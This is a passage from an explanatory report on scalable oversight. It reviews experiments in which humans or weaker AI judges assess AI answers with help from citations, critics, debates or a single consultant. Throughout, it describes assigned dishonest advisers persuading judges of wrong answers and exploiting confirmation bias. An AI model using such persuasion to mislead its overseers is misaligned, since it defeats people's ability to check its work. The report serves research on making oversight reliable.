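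### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

For their second experiment, the team recruited more committed people and gave them more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions in law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they saw a full answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web, without AI tools, to check whether it was correct. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

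Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of a Lojban word it had translated as "cry".

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answers | 74% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answers and research questions | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

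The difference between the two main groups was not significant. Among the 67 freelancers who took part first, those with research questions did slightly but significantly worse. Legal, medical and language experts later examined the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weak guidance than about guidance in general.

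The web-search group's results suggest that GPT-4's answers added little for people who could search, but the group was small and not randomly assigned. Its scores also varied widely. Two members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

On average, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually right, and a wrong answer can contain many true details that a search would confirm. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, quotes several freelancers' explanations, including one from a freelancer who had found "no information which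 specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

A rater who searches for errors and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose she gives the bridge summary a 75% chance of being correct, and knows that a wrong summary would have one error among its ten statements. She checks four statements at random. If the summary is wrong, she has a 60% chance of missing the error, so finding four true statements justifies raising her confidence to 83%. In the other 40% of wrong summaries, she finds the error and her confidence drops to zero. Over many wrong summaries, her average confidence falls from 75% to 50%.

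The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers went up. They may have given too much weight to supporting details, as Recchia and colleagues believe. They may also have found misleading sources, since whatever led GPT-4 to the wrong answer could mislead a person searching the web too.

The same bias could affect critique-assisted rating. A rater who expects a critic to be right may look for reasons to believe its comments, including the invented bugs that AI critiques sometimes contain. She may also dismiss a correct critique if she already trusts the model she is judging. Recchia and colleagues point out that this bias can arise without the rater seeing the model's answer first, because she may guess what it would be.

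### A court assistant that cites its evidence

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found a much better result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an experiment with an AI assistant for courts in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In debt cases, court staff must first check that the creditor's filing meets a list of legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and the filings run to about 55 pages.

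For each requirement, the assistant finds relevant pages and extracts quotes and tables. A program checks that each extract appears in the filing and discards any that don't. The model, GPT-4.1, then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Assisted students judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. They made 47% fewer errors about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, 62% fewer about the balance owed, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. All three items require searching many pages.

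The published rates make it possible to work out what kinds of errors the students avoided. Each group made 204 decisions per requirement.

| Requirement | Defects missed, unaided | Defects missed, assisted | Valid filings rejected, unaided | Valid filings rejected, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit (32 defects) | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Balance owed (14 defects) | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
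| Debtor's address (19 defects) | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 93 | 41 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid filings. A student who cannot find the debtor's address in 55 pages may conclude that it is missing, but with a highlighted quote she can see it at once. The assistant made little difference to the number of missed defects, partly because unaided students missed few. On a fourth requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did, assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unaided students 11. Worledge and colleagues caution that this difference comes from only one or two cases.

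### Does checkable evidence explain the difference?

The court study's results differ from the others' partly because of how often its AI was right. Averaged over the seven requirements, the AI assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, unaided students 88% and assisted students 94%. An assistant this accurate can raise average accuracy even if people rely on it too much. If it had the same effects as the candidate answers in Shi and colleagues' study, which added 7.3 points where the AI was right and subtracted 16.1 where it was wrong, accuracy would still rise by 0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1, or about 5.7 points. That is close to the gain in the court study.

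The average therefore cannot show whether the citations protected students from wrong advice. Looking only at the assistant's mistakes is a more direct check. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, assisted students corrected most of these mistakes, but unaided students tended to judge slightly more of the same cases correctly. Some over-reliance remained, even though students could open the evidence with one click. The experiment had no group that received the same recommendations without citations, so it cannot isolate the citations' effect.

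Jain and colleagues come closer to doing so, because they varied which parts of an AI fact-checker's work raters saw while keeping the task the same. The fact-checker's search results and quotations, unlike its verdicts, helped raters when it was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This supports the idea that showing raters evidence is safer than showing them a conclusion, although the benefit did not last.

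Raters also need evidence that is easy to find and interpret. The law students had the complete filing and a narrow question about it, such as whether it stated the date of the last payment. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could search the whole web, but often did not know enough law or surgery to tell which facts mattered.

Citations are least useful when the problem is something the AI left out. In the bridge example, the rater could confirm the misleading quote from page 4 in seconds and become more confident in the wrong date, because nothing on that page would send her to page 19.

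## Does debate help judges who cannot see the evidence?

In the bridge example, a second adviser would have an incentive to quote page 19, so the rater would not have to guess that such a page exists. In 2022 and 2023, a group at New York University published three experiments on whether human judges benefit from hearing both sides. People wrote most of the arguments, and in the 2023 experiment they stood in for future AI debaters. In the two 2022 experiments, reading arguments for both answers did not make judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

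### How the hidden-text task works

All three experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They kept only two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

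Two debaters read the story, and each defends an assigned answer. The judge never sees the story and cannot rely on general knowledge, because the plot is invented. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A debate then runs as follows:

1. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. It can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlights exact quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine.
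2. The judge comments, asks questions and gives a new probability for each answer.
3. The judge either stops or asks for another round, in which the debaters reply in turn.

Michael and colleagues give the example of a debate about "The Cool War", a story whose main character, Pashkov, is a Russian spy. The question was why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Debater A had the correct answer, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

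In the first round, A quoted a report that two Cubans had been arrested with a cache of arms and blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. B quoted Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge's confidence in B rose from 50% to 70%. The judge then asked A to show that the Russian was Pashkov and to explain why A had mentioned an ambulance.

A replied by quoting Pashkov calling himself short and fat, and explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance for the swap. The judge moved to 60% for A and asked B for the full conversation at the sale. In the last round, A quoted Pashkov leaving the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. B supplied part of the sale scene, which happened to include Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge stopped at 99% for A. When a consultant used the same line about disturbances to defend B's answer to a different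 judge, that judge got the question wrong.

Judges competed for the best average score, which was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the correct answer 90% scores −0.15 before the deduction for extra rounds, while giving it 1% scores −6.6. The formula therefore rewards honest doubt and makes confident mistakes very costly.

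### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

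The judges were 194 online workers. Unlike the judges in 2023, they could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. They saw the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with quotations and arguments. Accuracy varied with how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, so the table gives ranges.

| What the human judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% |
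| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments provided no further benefit. Jain and colleagues later found much the same in fact-checking. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this by having ten new writers add rebuttals to the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers among 32 freelancers in a trial round. For each judgment, they had up to five minutes with the story and could abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised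 this threshold to 75%.

| Final verdicts of human judges | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% threshold, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant. Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10 for how close it came to the best case possible. At least 85% of the sampled rebuttals responded directly to the argument they were meant to answer. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers could be partly right.

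### Skilled debaters and judges who ask questions

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Participants served as both debaters and judges, but no one judged two questions about the same story. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant in some sessions, but the judges were always human.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
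|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New characters quoted per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debate used about two-thirds as much text. The difference in accuracy is only just significant (p = 0.04), and because the samples are small, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

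The researchers also did not assign sessions to the conditions at random. They collected debates from February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. By then, the group of participants had changed, and they had more practice judging debates than consultancies. The result remained barely significant (p = 0.049) in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges.

Judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be too cautious in debates and too confident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Confident mistakes lower the score so much that a judge can pick the right answer three times out of four and still score below −1. The average judge scored below −1 in every condition except human debate,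 and would have done better to answer 50% and stop immediately.

### How judges and debaters went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages imply 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies and 24 in debates.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
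| Honest side did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |

The main problem in consultancy was missing evidence, as in the bridge example. Experienced judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation or to confront the consultant with the opposite interpretation of the story, but a more skilled consultant would be harder to question. More of the mistakes in debate than in consultancy look preventable, since a rule could require at least two rounds and a better debater would find the missing quotation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a better dishonest debater might cancel out that improvement.

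GPT-4 gave judges much less useful material than human debaters did. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans, and judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for humans. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. Judges could sometimes find the correct answer by asking it to summarise the whole story.

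These results come from a 2023 model, and Michael and colleagues did not heavily optimise its instructions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debate worked better than consultancy on the same task with AI debaters.

### What changed between the failures and the success

| | One-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
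| Exact quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuttals | None | One per side | Until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Who argues | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly trained debaters |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

Exact quotations alone cannot explain the success, because all three experiments included them. Nearly everything else changed between 2022 and 2023, so comparing the studies cannot show which change mattered.

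Michael and colleagues believe that leaving the length of debates open helped, because a debater who lies always risks another reply. In a pilot, they tried debates without questions from the judge. Judges stayed confused about basic points, and the honest debater often agreed to stop too soon. This is informal evidence that questions from the judge help.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that extra rounds of debate matter less. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that changing the number of turns had little effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. People may make better use of an extra round than these models did, particularly if they can ask questions.

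The best evidence on debater skill comes from the 2023 study, because people and GPT-4 did the same task under the same rules. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 78% of GPT-4 debates, but this difference could be due to chance.

The change of comparison matters at least as much. The question in 2022 was whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides, and in 2023 it was whether two advisers are better than one. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so the quotations alone may account for some of the 84% accuracy. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, so the amount of quoted text does not explain debate's advantage over consultancy. Having quotations from both sides may still be part of the explanation.

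### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) share Kenton and colleagues' concern that consultancy is an easy comparison to beat. The 2023 result depends on the even split between honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones convinced the judge about 88% of the time.

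| Share of human judges convinced | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| By the honest side | About 88% | 84% |
| By the dishonest side | 40% | 16% |

Adding an opponent made lying much less successful and only slightly reduced the honest side's success. How often the consultant is wrong does not affect this comparison, but it does affect average accuracy. If the consultant were wrong only 10% of the time and judges behaved the same way, they would be right in about 85% of cases (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60), slightly more than in debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were wrong about one time in seven.

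Yet a judge who accepted everything the better consultant said would be right 90% of the time without providing any oversight. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave this as a reason for the even split, in a reply to Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*. If both methods start from a 50% chance of being right, any gain in accuracy must come from the method. The researcher added that nobody would in practice want to use a consultant with only a 50% chance of being right.

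Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing an error rate. It is ln(p_true) − ln(p_false), where p_true is the probability the judge gives to the adviser's answer when that answer is true, and p_false is the probability when it is false. If we use the shares in the table as rough substitutes for these probabilities, consultancy scores about 0.8 and debate about 1.7.

Roger's alternative is to let the adviser choose which answer to defend and train it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are slightly easier to defend on average, but judges react unpredictably to individual arguments, a debate between assigned sides may do little better than chance. But an adviser trained on many such questions would get the most reward by always choosing the true answer. This depends on the truth being more convincing even when nobody argues against it. A commenter objected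 that a non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational, and would notice the problem only when comparing them.

Kenton and colleagues tested advisers that chose their own answers but were not trained to persuade. AI judges were equally convinced whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged that answer, the judges were slightly less accurate if it was right and much more accurate if it was wrong. This agrees with the pattern in the table above.

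"Double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but no rebuttals, is a harder comparison for debate. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest alternative to debate in the 2024 self-play study, which used an AI judge. Debate still did better in that study after training. Michael and colleagues did not test double consultancy, so part of their 10-point gain may come just from hearing both sides.

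Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an AI user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

### Does hiding the text decide the result in advance?

A judge who has not read the story can only guess, so almost any genuine quotation will help, and debate can easily beat judging without the text. A harder test is whether debate does as well as reading the text. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges did better with a debate than without the article, but no better than when they could read it. Michael and colleagues estimated that the best possible accuracy on their questions was about 92.5%, because some official answers were arguable or wrong. Debate fell 8.5 points short of that, and a judge who spent twenty minutes reading the story could probably do better.

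Experimenters hide the text from judges because future AI systems may know things their raters do not, and each new story lets them recreate that gap. Hiding the text also forces the judge to decide on the arguments alone, which is one reason *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used the design with AI judges. Michael and colleagues add that their debates revealed only a small part of each story, so the method might work for bodies of knowledge too large for any judge to read.

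Kenton and colleagues call it artificial to hide evidence from the judge, and argue that the gap between people and advanced AI will also involve reasoning and other skills. Missing information is different from a lack of skill because greater ability may not make up for it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges checked 1,100 claims without the source text. Some judges were more capable than others, but their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) differed by at most 0.022. A single quotation can supply missing information, but it cannot give a judge the skill to follow a difficult proof. Carro and colleagues therefore gave their debaters no private text and relied on differences in ability instead.

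The relevant result depends on whether the rater can open the source. The rater in the bridge example has the full history and ten minutes, so she is closer to the judges in the 2022 experiments, who benefited from quotations but not from arguments. The 2023 result applies more directly to a rater who cannot open the history.

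## Does debate help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

The rater in the bridge example can still reach the wrong verdict even with the town history open. She may already believe that the bridge opened in 1887, or she may lack the skill to follow an argument about an old engineering report. Debate would have to change her mind in the first case and make up for the missing skill in the second. Michael and colleagues tested neither, because their judges had no strong opinions about stories they had never read.

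Later experiments found modest gains for human judges on questions of public fact. AI judges of code, logic puzzles and mathematics gained only in some cases, and nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique.

### People who already hold an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Half accepted mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts who had checked the claims against journal articles supplied the answer key.

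A judge first decided whether a claim was true and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for a randomly chosen side. She could ask questions during the rounds, then judged the claim again.

| Accuracy of human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
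| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and the ten-point gap between their final scores is statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among the mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among the sceptics, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Debate's advantage differed because the two groups responded differently to consultancy's single adviser.

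Among judges with mainstream views, the opponent in a debate mainly protected correct beliefs from a misleading adviser. The published percentages imply that 36 of 83 wrong first verdicts became right in debates, about the same as the 35 of 83 in consultancies. But judges abandoned only 20 of 149 correct verdicts in debates, compared with 52 of 144 in consultancies.

Consultants were persuasive whichever side they argued for. In the combined published figures for both groups, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. When consultants are right half the time, the two effects cancel out. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, consultancy would match debate.

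Debate also improved judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the judges' score after debates and better than their score after consultancies.

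Two features of the design may exaggerate how much debate helps. Judges gave their first verdict at the start of a session that took about 11 minutes, and no group spent the same time examining the claim without an adviser. The AI models also received reference sources to cite, so the judges were partly in the position of someone who cannot see the evidence.

### A rise from below chance

Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. They recruited 507 people for five experiments, and each person took part in one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

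Each topic had a general belief, true or false, and pairs of specific statements that went with it. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to accept instead that the country only funded exploratory research into such flights. By design, about half of the judges in each experiment held the false general belief.

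| Experiment with human judges | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

Only the first rise, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made every judge doubt her first answer and guess at random, accuracy would have risen to about 50% without anyone learning which statement was true. This could account for nine of the sixteen percentage points.

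The significance test does not rule out that the judges were guessing. The test checks whether more judges moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and random guessing would produce that pattern in any group that starts below 50%. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part, which is too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing.

The low starting score was probably partly due to chance, since the other experiments also balanced true and false beliefs but started at 50% to 52%. In three of the experiments, judges answered the same question before and after a debate. Their pooled accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, using group sizes inferred from the percentages. In a sample of that size, 59% is clearly better than guessing, so the debates did convey some true information. But the improvement is closer to ten points than to sixteen, and the gap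 between debate and consultancy in the final scores could be due to chance.

Selecting judges this way makes the experiment a test of whether debate can draw people away from a false belief, not of how accurate ordinary raters would be. A typical group might contain far more or far fewer people who hold that belief. Verdicts that are right 59% of the time are also poor training data. Judges' confidence helped to identify the better verdicts. In the first and third experiments combined, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. At a threshold of 85%, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained.

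### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also grouped the judges from those two experiments into small panels. The panels' majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score for human judges in the study.

Part of this gain of nearly 20 points comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

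p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Individual judges were right about 47% of the time before the debates and 61% after them. The formula gives 0.46 for p = 0.47 and 0.66 for p = 0.61. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so it slightly lowers accuracy before the debates and raises accuracy after them. It helps only if debate has already brought most judges above 50%, and it helps less when judges make the same mistakes. A developer would also have to pay several people for each verdict.

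Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking with other judges for three to ten minutes, and 62.2% afterward. A discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, made no significant difference either.

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both used debates with three fixed rounds. Tan, Tsyplenkov et al. (2026) study a less structured format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

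### AI judges who can see the whole problem

The questions in these human experiments were hard mainly because people did not know the facts. Experiments with AI judges also cover tasks that require difficult reasoning.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on exam questions, school mathematics and logic problems that the judge could read in full. The debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compared with answering alone, judging a debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. On questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

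Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters as capable as itself. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most relevant to oversight, and they gained little or nothing. Debate may also have helped little because developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task.

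With nothing hidden, judges were about as accurate overall with a debate as with a single adviser that chose its own answer, even though the opponent in a debate helped them catch wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this by selecting the existing transcripts in which a model had defended the answer it would have given by itself.

Two years later, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from a freer kind of debate. In one version, two debaters each wrote a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, then argued about both. The AI judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. Across all versions, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. Judges who saw only the solutions usually did as well or better.

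Debate did worst when both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the verdict was right in only 11% of such debates. It was right in 62% of cases when two consultants each defended their own solution without replying to each other. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

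Most debate experiments cannot reveal the problem with assuming that one debater is right, because one debater always has the correct answer. But when raters compare real AI outputs, both answers may contain an error.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a different format. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, a copy of the same model, then decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. The two exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching consultancy format, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

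The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

Judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for wrong and correct solutions. The F1 score for wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected solutions that are wrong and the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. The score for correct solutions is calculated the same way, using accepted solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100.

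| Task | Debaters / AI judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
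| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare full debate with full consultancy (the column headed "Solution and its defence"). Debate helped in four of the eight when the comparison is with showing the judge only the solution. The counts differ because of gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points only because the proposer's defence had misled the judge. In all three mathematics rows, the judge did better with no defence.

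On the code and puzzle tasks where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable on these tasks. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. The useful part of the debate was therefore what this report calls critique-assisted rating, with an AI judge. This finding covers only single verdicts, since the experiments did not train any model on the results.

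One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, which could overstate debate's advantage because consultancy makes judges accept more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. In the five successes, debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points, and all five gains are significant. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini gained 10.8 points in accuracy and 14.0 in macro-F1. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.3.

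The same reader argued that this was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree. Testing a critic that looks for the truth gives no evidence about whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one.

### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of treating them as one more opinion.

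In the invented example below, a judge assesses 100 summaries, half of them wrong. Without help, the judge rejects 20 of the 50 wrong summaries and 10 of the 50 correct ones. A strong critic objects to 40 of the wrong summaries and 10 of the correct ones, and cites a page for each objection.

| | Wrong summaries rejected | Correct summaries rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20 | 10 | 60% |
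| Strong critic, judge checks the cited pages | 36 | 2 | 84% |
| Strong critic, judge copies the critic | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Strong critic, judge keeps to its first impression | 20 | 10 | 60% |
| Weak critic that makes the same mistakes as the judge | 20 | 10 | 60% |

When the judge checks the objections, it confirms 36 of the 40 valid ones and rejects 8 of the 10 false ones. In the fourth row, it sees that two models disagree about whether the summary is correct and goes with its first impression, so the critic's knowledge doesn't help. In the last row, the judge can't gain anything from the critic because the objections only repeat what the judge already thought.

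Copying the critic works almost as well here as checking the pages, but only because this critic is usually right. If it objected to 10 of the wrong summaries and 40 of the correct ones, a judge that copied it would be right 20% of the time. A judge that checked the pages could still dismiss most of the false objections.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning on correct verdicts to see whether real judges did their own checking. On code and puzzles, the judges that gained from debate worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise the arguments instead. Their critics were also no better than the judges at classifying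 solutions.

The evidence cannot separate the two conditions, because both held in three of the original five pairings and both failed in the other two. None of these pairings shows what happens when a judge checks a weak critic or fails to check a strong one. A critic with the same overall score as the judge could still help a careful judge if it made different mistakes. In these experiments, the critic and the judge came from the same company, and usually from the same model family, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

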